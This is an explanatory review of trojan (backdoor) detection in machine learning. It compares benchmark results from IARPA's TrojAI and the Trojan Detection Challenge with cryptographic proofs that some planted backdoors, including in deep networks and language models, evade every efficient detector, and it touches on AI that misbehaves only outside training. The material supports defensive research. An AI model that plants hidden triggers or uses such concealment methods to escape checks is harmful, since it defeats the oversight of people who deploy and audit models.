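# Do planted-trojan benchmarks represent the hardest hidden mechanisms?

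## Trojans and the benchmarks that test for them

In machine learning, a trojan is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model. The model works normally on ordinary inputs but misbehaves when an input contains a pattern the attacker chose. Many papers call this a "backdoor". Trojans are a risk for anyone who runs a model that someone else trained, because ordinary test inputs lack the pattern and so don't reveal the misbehaviour. Researchers have proposed many methods for finding trojans, and they compare them on benchmarks, which are collections of clean and trojaned models that a method has to tell apart. The methods often score well, although cryptographers have proved that some trojans escape every efficient detector.

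### A stop sign with a yellow square

The standard example of a trojan is in a traffic-sign classifier. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to recognise U.S. street signs and planted a trojan that made it classify a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign. The network lost less than 1% of its accuracy on signs without the note. *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, a talk by Majurski, Juba and colleagues (2020) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the method as adding a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares to the training data, each labelled "speed limit sign", so that the network learns the trojan during training.

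A trojaned network can be thought of as two networks, one that classifies signs and one that detects only yellow squares, with a final step that lets the second override the first. An attacker usually cannot deliver two networks, because the buyer has specified the architecture and would notice the extra one. Poisoned training data instead pushes the weights of a single network towards values that do both jobs.

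The yellow square is the trigger, the input pattern that activates the trojan. Reading "speed limit" is the target behaviour, which is what the model is meant to do when the trigger is present. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target behaviour, so a classifier that reads 97 of 100 stickered stop signs as speed limit signs has an ASR of 97%.

Gu and colleagues put the attacker's aims as two conditions. Let F_honest be the network that an honest trainer would have returned, F_adv the attacker's network, and P(x) = 1 if input x carries the trigger. Then the attacker wants:

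- accuracy of F_adv on the buyer's validation data ≥ a*, where a* is the accuracy the buyer insists on;
- F_adv(x) = l(x) ≠ F_honest(x) for every x with P(x) = 1, where l(x) is the label the attacker prefers.

Ordinary testing fails because of the first condition. The second is an ideal, and ASR measures how close a real attack comes to it. In this account, the attacker may use any means to meet the two conditions, including poisoning the data, altering the training settings, or writing the parameters by hand. The threat was therefore broader from the start than data poisoning, which the paper's experiments mostly used. The trojans were also fairly durable. After a trojaned U.S. sign classifier was retrained to read Swedish signs, its accuracy was on average 25% lower when the trigger appeared.

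A trojan is one kind of hidden mechanism, which is any part of a model that produces behaviour ordinary testing does not reveal, whether or not anybody put it there. Planted and unplanted mechanisms are hard to tell apart from the outside. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* that a network that keeps misreading one kind of sign may contain a trojan or may just have been badly trained. This confusion produced false alarms throughout the research programme they describe.

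### Three jobs that share a name

People use "trojan detection" for at least three jobs, and a method that does one of them well may be useless for the others.

One task is deciding whether a model is trojaned. A detector for this task takes a whole network and returns a score for how likely it is to contain a trojan. It gets no triggered inputs, because only the attacker knows the trigger. A buyer who has received a model but not yet deployed it is in the same position. Most benchmark scores measure performance on this task.

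Recovering the trigger requires more than detecting a trojan, because the defender must also find out what the pattern looks like, where it sits and which behaviour it sets off. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023) reports on a 2022 competition that scored these questions separately from detection. The best entry at telling trojaned from clean networks scored 99.98 out of 100 on the contest's measure. The best entry at naming the target label was right 98.6% of the time. The best entry at marking the region of the image where the trigger sat reached an overlap of 28.4% with the true region. The networks differed from track to track, so these figures do not describe one set of models, but they show that a defender can reliably flag a trojaned network without being able to show what activates it.

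The remaining task is to recognise triggered inputs as they arrive, so that a defender running a model that may well be trojaned can refuse them. This can work without establishing whether the model is trojaned. Unlike the buyer, the defender has the trigger available to examine, because it is somewhere in the input. Reese and colleagues describe a method from the contractor Peraton that disturbs a set of clean inputs in various ways, records how the model's outputs shift, and rejects any new input whose outputs shift differently. Another method, from SRI International, trains a separate network to judge each input by comparing the activations it produces in the model with those of reference images. The network judged 81% of inputs correctly with one reference image and 90% with 300.

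### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

Weight analysis looks for trojans in statistics of a model's parameters, without running the model. The analyst takes a large set of models already known to be clean or trojaned and computes figures for each layer, such as the minimum, maximum and mean weight, the size of the weight matrix and its leading singular values. An ordinary classifier learns which combinations of figures go with trojans, and the analyst then applies it to the suspect model. A team at the University of California San Diego offers one explanation of why this works for trojans that send every kind of input to the same class. That class has to accept a far wider range of internal features than the others do, so positive weights build up in its row of the network's final layer, and the analyst can find it by summing each row. The method is fast and needs no input data, but it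 requires a large labelled collection of models. According to Reese and colleagues, it is also less effective in big networks, where the traces of a trojan become statistically insignificant. It gives a probability that the model is trojaned but doesn't identify a trigger that would confirm it.

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct a trigger from the model's behaviour. The defender takes some clean images and a suspected target class, then adjusts a candidate patch step by step, following the gradient of the network's output, until pasting the patch onto the images flips them to that class. The defender repeats the search for other classes and compares the results. An unusually small patch that flips nearly everything is suspicious, because a planted trigger tends to be smaller and easier to find than a pattern that happens to fool the network. A word cannot be adjusted in small steps the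 way a pixel can, so one method for text, PICCOLO, replaces each unknown word with a set of probabilities over the whole vocabulary and adjusts those. These searches are slow, and for one set of object-detection models, existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model when the rules allowed ten minutes. The method also relies on the trigger being consistent and small, and the defender must find a way to filter out the patches that fool even clean networks.

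Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the more successful of the two approaches, particularly as the models grew. They report results mostly as AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen trojaned model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A Purdue University team's inversion methods scored between 0.90 and 1.00 in the twelve rounds listed for it. Another team's inversion methods scored as low as 0.61 in one of the same rounds, so using trigger inversion does not by itself guarantee a high score.

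### How TrojAI builds a benchmark

Most of these figures come from TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence community. IARPA announced it in February 2019, and work began in 2020. An extension in 2022 added more kinds of model and the goal of removing trojans as well as finding them. NIST and three other laboratories built the tests. Contracted research teams built the detectors, and outside groups could enter too. The final report appeared in January 2026.

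The programme assumes that a buyer who has seen little or none of the training data must decide whether to trust a finished model that somebody else trained. IARPA's *TrojAI* page gives the example of a classifier that separates soldiers from civilians and has learned to count anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. The trigger should be rare in normal use, or people would notice the errors, and the attacker should be able to produce it at will. Vetting the training data was largely outside the programme's scope. So was having a person study the model's inputs and outputs, because the goal was software that delivers a verdict by itself.

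Researchers have to plant the trojans themselves because no collection of real ones exists. Reese and colleagues write that TrojAI's detectors have so far found no coordinated attack in models from public repositories. This is mildly reassuring at best, since some trojans could have evaded the detectors.

NIST's documentation for the first round, *image-classification-jun2020*, from June 2020, describes 1,000 training models of three standard architectures, each of which sorts invented traffic signs into five classes with more than 99% accuracy. To make the training images, NIST pasted the signs onto photographs of roads and varied the weather, angle, position and zoom. It trained half the models on poisoned data, in which some signs had a single-coloured polygon with three to twelve sides added and their labels changed. The polygon covered roughly 6% or 20% of the sign, and the poisoned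 images made up roughly 10% or 50% of the target class. Each model came with example images that a detector could run it on.

The builders varied polygon size, poisoning rate and architecture to learn what makes a trojan hard to find. None of the three predicted difficulty in that round. Because of a software bug, four training models and two test models were labeled "poisoned" but contained no trigger.

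Each detection round divides its models into training, test and, in most rounds, holdout sets. The training set is public and comes with the answers, while the test set stays on NIST's machines. Teams submit their detectors as self-contained software packages. NIST runs them on the test models without a network connection and posts the scores on a public leaderboard. Teams can submit again after about twelve hours, so with enough attempts a team could tune its detector to the test models by trial and error. The holdout set is meant to catch this. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) reported that several teams had met the success criteria on the holdout models too, and concluded that the field as a whole had not overfitted the test set.

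Later rounds gave the teams fewer training models, down from 1,000 in the first round to one clean model and one trojaned model in some of the last. The reasoning was that a real buyer would not have hundreds of labelled examples.

By the end, the evaluators had released or sequestered 19,264 models, about half of them trojaned. The models ranged in size from a few small layers to 9 billion parameters. The totals below are sums of the counts Reese and colleagues give for each dataset.

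| Kind of model | Datasets | Models | Typical task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (before large language models) | 6 | 6,882 | judging sentiment, finding names, answering questions |
| Image classification | 6 | 6,790 | recognising traffic signs |
| Cyber security | 6 | 2,568 | flagging malware and botnet traffic |
| Reinforcement learning | 4 | 1,912 | steering an agent through a small simulated world |
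| Object detection | 2 | 918 | drawing boxes around objects in a scene |
| Large language models | 3 | 194 | continuing text, following instructions |
| Total | 27 | 19,264 | |

So the headline figure is based mainly on image classifiers and older text models, which make up 71% of the collection. Large language models make up 1% of the models but take up a quarter of the storage. Two teams achieved a perfect AUC in the April 2024 language-model round, which had a test set of 12 models.

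The evaluators trained the models to be as accurate as possible and, within reason, resistant to adversarial examples (inputs optimised to fool a network that has no trojan), so that detectors would not flag a model just because it was poorly trained. They also left a further 28,235 models out of the rounds. Some were spares, and others fell short of the standards for release, which according to the Department of Commerce's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* entry for these models covered accuracy and attack success rate. Excluding models that fell short makes sense for a fair contest, since a "trojaned" model ought to contain a working trojan, but it makes weak or partly working trojans rarer in the benchmark than in the full output of the process that made it.

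### The Trojan Detection Challenge

The competition that Mazeika and colleagues ran in 2022 was narrower than TrojAI but used a more capable attacker. It covered only image classifiers. The organisers trained 3,000 networks for the main track, 1,000 each for training, validation and testing. Half were trojaned, and the networks were spread evenly over four well-known image collections. The triggers were either small patches of random pixels or a faint random pattern blended into the whole image. To make the trojaned networks, the organisers started from clean ones and planted the trojan by further training, with added penalties that kept the result close to an ordinary clean network and made it ignore near-misses of the trigger. Contestants could not train extra trojaned networks, which would have favoured whoever had the most computing power.

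In a separate track, each team received specifications for 200 trojans and had to plant them in handwritten-digit classifiers with an attack success rate above 97%, while keeping the performance of three standard detectors as close to chance as possible. The organisers then trained 1,000 new networks, half of them with trojans planted using the method of one of the three best teams, and asked contestants to find the trojans. The standard detectors scored between 49 and 60 on a scale where 50 is chance, while two teams scored 100. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that a new detector may still catch a trojan that evades existing ones. They were surprised that the winners in both detection rounds worked directly on the networks' parameters. In the main track, the winner fed simple summary statistics for each layer into simple regression models.

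That result is encouraging for defenders, but contestants in the main track trained on 1,000 labelled networks from the same process that produced the test networks. TrojAI's rounds work the same way, with fewer labelled models in the later rounds. The organisers of each wrote one recipe (the architectures, training data, kinds of trigger and method of planting them) and drew both the public and the hidden models from it. That recipe is the benchmark distribution, and a high AUC shows that a detector can separate clean from trojaned models when both come from it. A buyer's model comes from somewhere else, and whoever planted a trojan in it had no reason to follow the recipe, so it is unclear which models outside the benchmark a good score is evidence about.

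## What the impossibility theorems prove

Theory shows that a good benchmark score is no evidence about some models built in ways that no benchmark includes. Cryptographers have described trojans that no efficient detector can find, and have proved this from assumptions that much of modern encryption also needs. Each proof covers a particular kind of network and detector, so how far it undercuts a benchmark result depends on those details.

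### What "undetectable" means

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines "undetectable" precisely. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The bank can check the classifier's accuracy on its own data, but the company could still sell customers a service that tells them how to change the last digits of the requested amount so that the classifier approves the loan.

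The definition starts from an honest training algorithm, Train, which takes data and returns a classifier h that answers +1 or −1. A trojan consists of two further algorithms:

- Backdoor takes the same data and returns a classifier h̃ and a secret key.
- Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns an input x′ within a small distance γ of x for which h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

This makes the trigger more general than a yellow square. The trigger is whatever small change the key-holder computes, which may differ for each input, and the target behaviour is the opposite of the answer the classifier would otherwise give.

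A trojan is undetectable with respect to Train if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h. An algorithm counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, the security parameter. This is a number, such as the length of a secret key, that the attacker can raise to make the trojan harder to find. For every efficient algorithm A that outputs 0 or 1, the definition requires that

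|Pr[A outputs 1 on h] − Pr[A outputs 1 on h̃]| ≤ n^(−ω(1)).

The right-hand side stands for a quantity that shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² and every other fraction of that form as n grows. The two main versions differ in what A has to work with:

- Under black-box undetectability, A can only submit inputs to the model and read the outputs.
- Under white-box undetectability, A receives a complete description of the model, which for a neural network means every weight and connection.

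Goldwasser and colleagues also give a weaker definition for a buyer who learns only averages, such as the error rate on validation data, but their constructions meet the stronger definitions. All of these definitions concern a detector that has a model but no triggered input, as in TrojAI and the main track of the Trojan Detection Challenge. Such a detector would have an AUC very close to 0.5 against an undetectable trojan.

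Undetectable "with respect to Train" means that a trojaned network is hard to tell apart from the clean models that Train produces. The same network might look very odd to a buyer who expected a model from a different training procedure. The definition also describes what happens as n grows, so it doesn't quantify how hard a trojan is to detect in a network of a given size.

### Signatures and random features

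Goldwasser and colleagues prove undetectability for three constructions.

| Construction | Models covered | Assumption | What the attacker controls | What the detector has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signatures | Any model with a long enough input | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | The finished model, to which the attacker adds a component | Queries only |
| Random Fourier features | Networks with one hidden layer of cosine units | Finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices is hard, even for quantum computers | Only the random numbers that training uses | All weights and the training data |
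| Random ReLU features | Networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero | Finding a fully connected group of nodes hidden in a random graph is hard | Only the random numbers that training uses | All weights and the training data |

A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The signature trojan changes the model's answers only when the input contains a valid signature, so finding an input on which the trojaned and original models disagree would require forging a signature. If no efficient algorithm can forge one, an efficient detector that only submits queries gets the same answers from both models and cannot tell them apart. The trigger changes at most n + 1 bits of the input, where n is the length of the signature.

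The proof also shows that no efficient procedure can find an input on which the trojaned model differs from the original, even with a full description of the trojaned model. Trigger inversion therefore cannot recover this trigger, because finding it would mean forging a signature. A defender can still analyze the weights and inspect the architecture. The part of the network that checks signatures is visible, and Goldwasser and colleagues accept that a defender may be able to work out that the model has a trojan. They show that a network four layers deep can check certain lattice-based signatures, so this part need not make a deep network any deeper, but they have not proved that it would be hard to distinguish from the rest of the network.

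Seeing many triggered inputs does not help a defender make a new one. Recognising them is easier, because checking a signature doesn't require the secret key. A defender who had located the checking component could use it to screen inputs as they arrive.

The Fourier-feature trojan hides from a detector that reads everything. The network computes

h(x) = sign of Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)),

where each gᵢ is a vector of random numbers from a bell curve and each bᵢ is a random shift. Training sets only the output weights wᵢ. The attacker follows this procedure faithfully on the buyer's own data, except that the gᵢ come from a slightly different distribution with a secret direction in it. Adding that direction to any input turns every cosine into almost exactly its negative, so the sum changes sign and the classifier changes its answer.

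The proof of undetectability is a reduction, showing that a successful detector would solve a problem that cryptographers believe nobody can solve efficiently. If a detector could tell trojaned networks of this kind from clean ones, someone with a batch of vectors of unknown origin could train an output layer on top of them and run the detector on the result to learn which distribution the vectors came from. Goldwasser and colleagues build on a proof by Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang that telling these distributions apart is as hard as finding approximately shortest vectors in lattices, a problem that underlies encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The argument makes no assumption about how the detector works, so it covers weight analysis, trigger inversion and any efficient method invented later. The proof for ReLU networks has the same structure, with a different hidden pattern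 in the random weights.

The drawback of this stronger concealment is that other people can copy the trigger. The attacker always activates the trojan by adding the same key to the input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract to find the key and use it on any other input.

Most networks are also trained after their weights are randomly initialized, and as of 2022 nobody had shown that the Fourier-feature trojan could survive that training. The signature trojan usually survives, because ordinary inputs never activate the signature-checking component, so gradient descent doesn't change it. More generally, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rebuild any network as three copies that vote. Changing any single weight then has no effect on the output, so gradient descent leaves the network unchanged. A defender who could read the weights would presumably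 notice the three copies.

Goldwasser and colleagues' theorems are narrower than their conclusion that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". The theorems establish this for every model only when the detector is limited to queries. For a detector that can read the weights, they cover two kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer whose weights stay fixed during training.

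### Deeper networks and language models

A theorem from July 2026 removes the restriction to one hidden layer. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, cover feedforward networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a random matrix that compresses n input numbers into a much smaller number m, and it stays frozen during training.
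- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

The trojan's key z is a list of n numbers, each +1 or −1. Adding z to any input x changes every coordinate but barely changes the network's output. An attacker who has the key might use such pairs of inputs, x and x + z, to cause a false match or a false negative in a sensitive system.

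The concealment holds even against a detector with unlimited computing power. Bogdanov and colleagues bound the total variation distance between clean and trojaned networks, which is the largest difference in probability that any test could detect. For a first layer that compresses n numbers into m, the bound is about √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. If the layer compresses a million numbers into a thousand, this is roughly 0.03 before constants and logarithms. The bound is small but not negligible under the 2022 definition, and an efficient detector can gain an advantage of about this order.

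The attacker in effect chooses z, a list of +1s and −1s, and then a random matrix that sends z almost to zero. This makes a matrix more likely to be chosen if it sends many such lists almost to zero. But almost all random matrices of this shape do so for about the same number of lists, so the distance is small.

Clean networks of this kind therefore contain such lists too. The trojaned network is special only because somebody knows one of them. The cryptographic assumption is needed to show that nobody else can find one as good. When n is 20 times m, the matrix shrinks some lists to around a millionth of the typical size, while the best known efficient algorithm finds lists that shrink only to about a fifth, ignoring constants. In this case, whether the model is trojaned depends almost entirely on what the person who trained it knows, rather than on its weights.

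In *Backdoors in ML*, a guest lecture at MIT while the paper was under review, Vafa (2026) noted that the theorem has no hard limit on depth. In the published bound, however, each extra layer weakens the key-holder's advantage over other people by a factor of 100 or more if the network uses a common default activation function. The attacker can make up for a factor of 100 by raising the compression ratio n/m by about seven.

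A trojan can be undetectable without giving the key-holder an advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues find that someone without the key to the Fourier-feature trojan can efficiently outdo the key-holder at producing adversarial examples for that network. In the deep-network theorem, the key-holder's advantage grows exponentially with n/m.

In a small example, Bogdanov and colleagues also trained a network to place similar items of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST picture collection close together, and planted a trojan in it. The network placed an ankle boot significantly closer to its trojaned version than to another boot. They present this as a proof of concept and do not claim a robust attack.

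Kalavasis and colleagues (2024), whose work Bogdanov and colleagues summarise, prove white-box undetectability for a class of neural networks and language models using indistinguishability obfuscation. This kind of obfuscator rewrites programs so that if two programs behave identically, nobody can efficiently tell their rewritten versions apart. Goldwasser and colleagues had thought that obfuscation used naively would not hide a trojan from someone reading the weights. The later theorem requires honest models to contain obfuscated circuits too, so finding one does not reveal a trojan. Bogdanov and colleagues consider these honest models contrived and the method far too inefficient for practical use.

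Draguns and colleagues (2024) also worked on language models, but their result is a demonstration. Bogdanov and colleagues class it as empirical and know of no proof of undetectability for it. They also describe two 2026 papers on image classifiers. One proves that efficient detectors fail on certain trojans in pre-trained classifiers, a setting closer to how people obtain models. The other reports experiments in which its trojans withstood several defences.

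### A game about recognising the trigger

A detector given only a model may have no chance of finding a backdoor. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, therefore uses a game to study what a defender can do once a triggered input arrives. Its results are about recognising triggered inputs, so they do not directly apply to classifying models, which is what benchmarks score.

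The game fixes a class F of functions that answer 0 or 1, and a small number ε. It then runs as follows:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and a clean function f from F.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a trojaned function f* from F that disagrees with f on x* but on no more than a share ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f* with the trigger x*. The defender can read the whole function, can draw further inputs from D with the function's answers, and must accept or reject.

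The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

The random trigger is the main restriction on the attacker, and the defender needs it. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with functions that return 1 on a single input and 0 everywhere else. An attacker who learned the trigger x* before choosing f could make f return 1 only at x* and f* return 1 only at some other random point. Whichever function the coin flip selected, the defender would receive a function that returns 1 at one random point, along with an unrelated random input, and could only guess which function it was.

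With the rules as they stand, a defender with unlimited computing time does well or badly according to the class's VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers, and it measures how flexible the class is. The best achievable confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε)),

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender approaches certainty exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/VC(F). In a class with VC dimension 1,000, a trojan that alters one input in a million leaves the best defender with an error rate on the order of one in a thousand, while a trojan that alters one input in a hundred may leave nothing better than a guess.

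The defender works out what the clean function would have answered. To do this, the defender draws a sample small enough that it probably misses every input on which f and f* disagree, learns a function from that sample, and compares its prediction with the answer given. Repeating this with fresh samples and taking a majority vote removes most of the remaining error. A rarer trigger helps the defender, because a function with one tiny exception at a random place must be unusual for its class.

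This method can take exponential time, but if an efficient algorithm can learn the class, the defender can use that algorithm instead. Efficient learning here means probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in which the algorithm uses a reasonable number of examples to produce a function that is nearly always right. So every class that is efficiently PAC learnable is also efficiently defendable. The converse is false, at least in a model of computation where programs can consult a shared random function. In that model, Christiano and colleagues construct a class that no algorithm can learn efficiently but that is easy to defend, because any two of its functions differ on about half of all inputs and the attacker therefore has no valid f* to choose.

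If one-way functions and efficient indistinguishability obfuscators exist, polynomial-size Boolean circuits are not efficiently defendable. This holds even when the trojan alters only one of the 2ⁿ inputs, although a defender with unlimited time would almost always win in that case. The clean circuit computes a function whose answers look random to anyone without its key. An intermediate circuit computes the same function but stores the correct answer at the trigger separately. Because the two circuits behave identically, obfuscation makes them indistinguishable to an efficient defender. Flipping the stored answer gives the trojaned circuit, and an efficient defender can't detect the flip because the correct answer already looked random. Neural networks can compute anything that such circuits can, so the result also holds for any class of networks broad enough to include them.

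Defence can be much easier in a simpler class, such as decision trees. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. When inputs are uniformly random and the tree has polynomially many leaves, the defender need only reject inputs that reach too deep a leaf. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than one chance in a million of reaching a leaf at depth 30 or more. If a trojan alters very few inputs, an altered input must reach a deep leaf in either the clean or the trojaned tree. A random input is unlikely to reach one in the clean tree, so the deep leaf is probably in the trojaned tree, where the defender can detect it. The check takes no longer than running the tree once.

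Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it is based on how the model reached its answer. They would like more examples, but there is a problem with the obvious extension to Boolean formulas. Thomas Read found a formula with a trojan on one input in which every gate still receives every pattern of inputs at least an eighth of the time, so no gate looks suspicious. Whether shallow circuits are efficiently defendable is an open question.

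### What "hardest" means

The theorems about models and the benchmark results can both be true because they make different kinds of claims. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that there is an attack that no efficient detector can catch. A team that tops a leaderboard has shown that its detector succeeds against the attacks in the benchmark. The hypothetical AUCs below illustrate how these results are compatible.

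| | Patch trigger (in the benchmark) | Blended trigger (in the benchmark) | Cryptographic trojan (not in it) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Detector 2 | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Any future efficient detector | unknown | unknown | 0.50 |

The benchmark result covers the top row of the table through the second column, and the theorem covers the entire last column. The two would conflict only if someone had detected trojans of the last kind in the benchmark. The first TrojAI round planted its trojans with poisoned data, and Goldwasser and colleagues expect data poisoning to leave traces that a detector can find, which is consistent with the leaderboard results.

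"Hardest" has no fixed meaning until someone names a set of attacks and a set of detectors. An attack's difficulty can then be defined by how well the best of those detectors does against it, and the hardest attack is the one on which that best score is lowest. In symbols, its score is

min over attacks A of max over detectors D of success(D, A).

In the first two columns of the table, the best scores are 0.97 and 0.95, so the blended trigger is the harder of the two to detect. A buyer who must choose one detector before knowing the attack faces a harder problem, because the minimum over attacks is now taken before the maximum over detectors. Detector 1's lowest score in those columns is 0.93 and Detector 2's is 0.71, so the buyer can count on 0.93. This guaranteed score can never exceed the best score on the hardest attack, here 0.95, and in real contests the gap can be large. In the evasive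 track of the Trojan Detection Challenge, newly built detectors caught every trojan designed to evade the standard ones.

Of all the trojans a capable attacker could plant, the cryptographic ones are the hardest, because they hold detectors to about chance and no attack can push the best detector much below that. A benchmark made up of trojans this hard would give every entrant a score of about 0.5 and could not rank them, so a benchmark on which somebody scores well does not consist of the hardest mechanisms in this sense. The useful comparison is with a smaller set, such as the trojans that real attackers would plant, but the theorems do not show what the hardest trojan in that set is like.

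### Whether the constructions are too special

Detector builders can fairly object that nobody ships networks like the ones in the theorems. The white-box proofs mostly need a layer of random weights that training never changes, or clean models that already contain obfuscated circuits. The Fourier-feature trojan also needs an attacker who controls the random numbers. A buyer can prevent this attack by providing those numbers, but the supplier must then prove that the training used them. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that proving this takes considerably more work than the training itself, and that the proof doesn't help a buyer who relies on the supplier's expertise to choose a training method.

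The objection fails when the claim is that a detector finds trojans in general, because one counterexample refutes that claim and the attacker gets to choose it. The signature trojan can be planted in any model and defeats any defence that depends on finding the trigger, and Goldwasser and colleagues think it is simple enough to be practical. White-box trojans, which were restricted to networks with one hidden layer in 2022, had also been extended to networks with many by 2026.

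A trojan can also evade every existing detector without a proof that it is undetectable. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin planted trojans by editing weights by hand, and Goldwasser and colleagues think it plausible that some of those methods are undetectable in the formal sense. Christiano and colleagues, who study their game as an analogy for AI systems that misbehave only outside training, doubt that ordinary training would ever produce their obfuscated circuit. They think it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in some looser sense. These judgements of plausibility don't establish how common such networks are.

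The objection has more force when the claim is modest. If a vendor says only that a detector catches trojans planted by poisoning the training data, the theorems are no reason to doubt it. They also don't rule out detection by a defender who knows more than they assume. In the circuit construction of Christiano and colleagues, a defender who had the original key that the attacker used to build the function could easily spot the trigger.

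## What the defender is allowed to see and know

TrojAI and the Trojan Detection Challenge gave each detector access to the complete model. They also gave teams information that a model's weights don't contain, such as labelled example models. A buyer may have much less. The table lists what the benchmarks provide and which detectors depend on it.

| What the defender gets | Detectors that depend on it | Who would have it in practice |
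|---|---|---|
| The weights | Weight analysis, and trigger inversion that follows gradients | Anyone who holds a copy of the model, but not a customer who only sends it queries |
| A known, standard architecture | Weight analysis that learned from other models of that architecture | Buyers of common kinds of model |
| Clean sample inputs | Trigger inversion | Almost any buyer |
| Labelled clean and trojaned models | Weight analysis, and some trigger inversion | Hardly anyone, unless they make the models themselves |
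| A reference model | Weight analysis of fine-tuned models | Someone checking a modified copy of a public model |
| The kind of target behaviour | Trigger inversion | A buyer with a particular attack in mind |

### Access to the weights

White-box access is an obvious possible explanation when benchmark scores look too good. Weight analysis uses only the weights, and most trigger inversion needs gradients, which a defender can compute only from the weights. The proof for the signature trojan also assumes that the detector can only send queries.

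The defender's access to the weights cannot explain why the benchmarks and the theorems give such different results, because the proofs for the Fourier-feature trojan and for deep networks also hold when the defender has that access.

Labelled examples would not help against the Fourier-feature trojan either. A defender who knew the attacker's method but not the key could make their own, training clean models honestly and trojaned ones with new keys. The proof covers every efficient defender, including this one. The trojans in the benchmarks are detectable because of how the organisers planted them. Side information matters more when comparing a contest team with a buyer, who may face the same ordinary trojan with less information.

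Some detectors don't need the model's weights. BAIT, which the Purdue team built for language models, needs only the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). It looks for trojans that make a model produce one fixed sentence. Such a model has learned the sentence so thoroughly that each token makes the next one likely, even after a harmless prompt with no trigger. BAIT therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of a hidden sentence and follows the most likely continuations. If the probabilities stay high across many harmless prompts, the model is probably trojaned. In tests on 125 language models, Reese and colleagues report an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for methods that searched for a trigger and a target together. Three of the models were closed OpenAI models that the team had trojaned through the company's fine-tuning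 service.

### Example inputs and example models

Trigger inversion needs clean inputs to alter, and BAIT needs harmless prompts to estimate probabilities. With only a few prompts, the estimates are so noisy that the true next token may not rank first, so BAIT follows several candidates at each step. These requirements are modest, since a buyer who intends to use a model will have inputs to test it on.

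Labelled models are much harder to get, and weight analysis depends on them more than other methods do. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) treats each weight as a separate feature. Its method keeps the 1,000 weights that best separate labelled clean and trojaned models, and fits a linear classifier to them. It generally needs about 50 labelled models, which must share an architecture so that their weights correspond.

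One TrojAI round supplied 210 training models across nine combinations of task and architecture, or about 23 for each. Many of the classifiers trained on them performed poorly. After Huster and colleagues added models from the test set, which the organisers had by then released, the nine classifiers averaged an AUC of 0.77. A buyer could in principle make the example models, but would have to guess how the attacker planted the trojan and pay for dozens of training runs.

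TrojAI's evaluators partly tested this dependence by releasing fewer training models. In two rounds in spring 2021, teams had to find trojans in models that classify the sentiment of a text. The March round provided 1,656 training models and the April round provided 48. The Purdue team's trigger inversion scored 0.94 in both, while the AUC of a method from Indiana University Bloomington fell from 0.95 to 0.79. The rounds may have differed in other ways, so the smaller training set may not have caused the drop. But labelled models do help some inversion methods. SRI's TopoTrigger, which works on images, passes its candidate triggers to a classifier trained on labelled models, and its accuracy grew by about 10% for every tenfold increase in the number of those models.

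Other methods need few or no labelled models. The University of California San Diego team looked for an unusually large row sum in a network's final layer, and could do so by running a standard test for a single outlier on the suspect model alone. However, these sums vary naturally between architectures and datasets, so the test improves when the defender has labelled networks to set the threshold with.

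Another approach uses distillation. The defender trains new "student" networks to copy the suspect model's answers, then tests statistically whether the students differ from the original. A student that sees only clean inputs has little chance to learn the trojan, which may be why a trojaned original differs from its students. Reese and colleagues count this among the most successful low-data methods. They also write that most teams adapted their methods to work with fewer trojaned examples, or none.

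This is weaker evidence than it seems about a buyer who has one model and no examples. The teams had years of earlier rounds to learn from, and Reese and colleagues report that the teams used those rounds to make their detectors more general. A team with a dozen training models could therefore already know a great deal about how NIST plants trojans. Only one dataset in the programme's list has just one clean and one trojaned training model, and it belongs to a contest in removing trojans rather than detecting them. The two language-model detection rounds came with 12 and 11 training models.

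### A clean model to compare with

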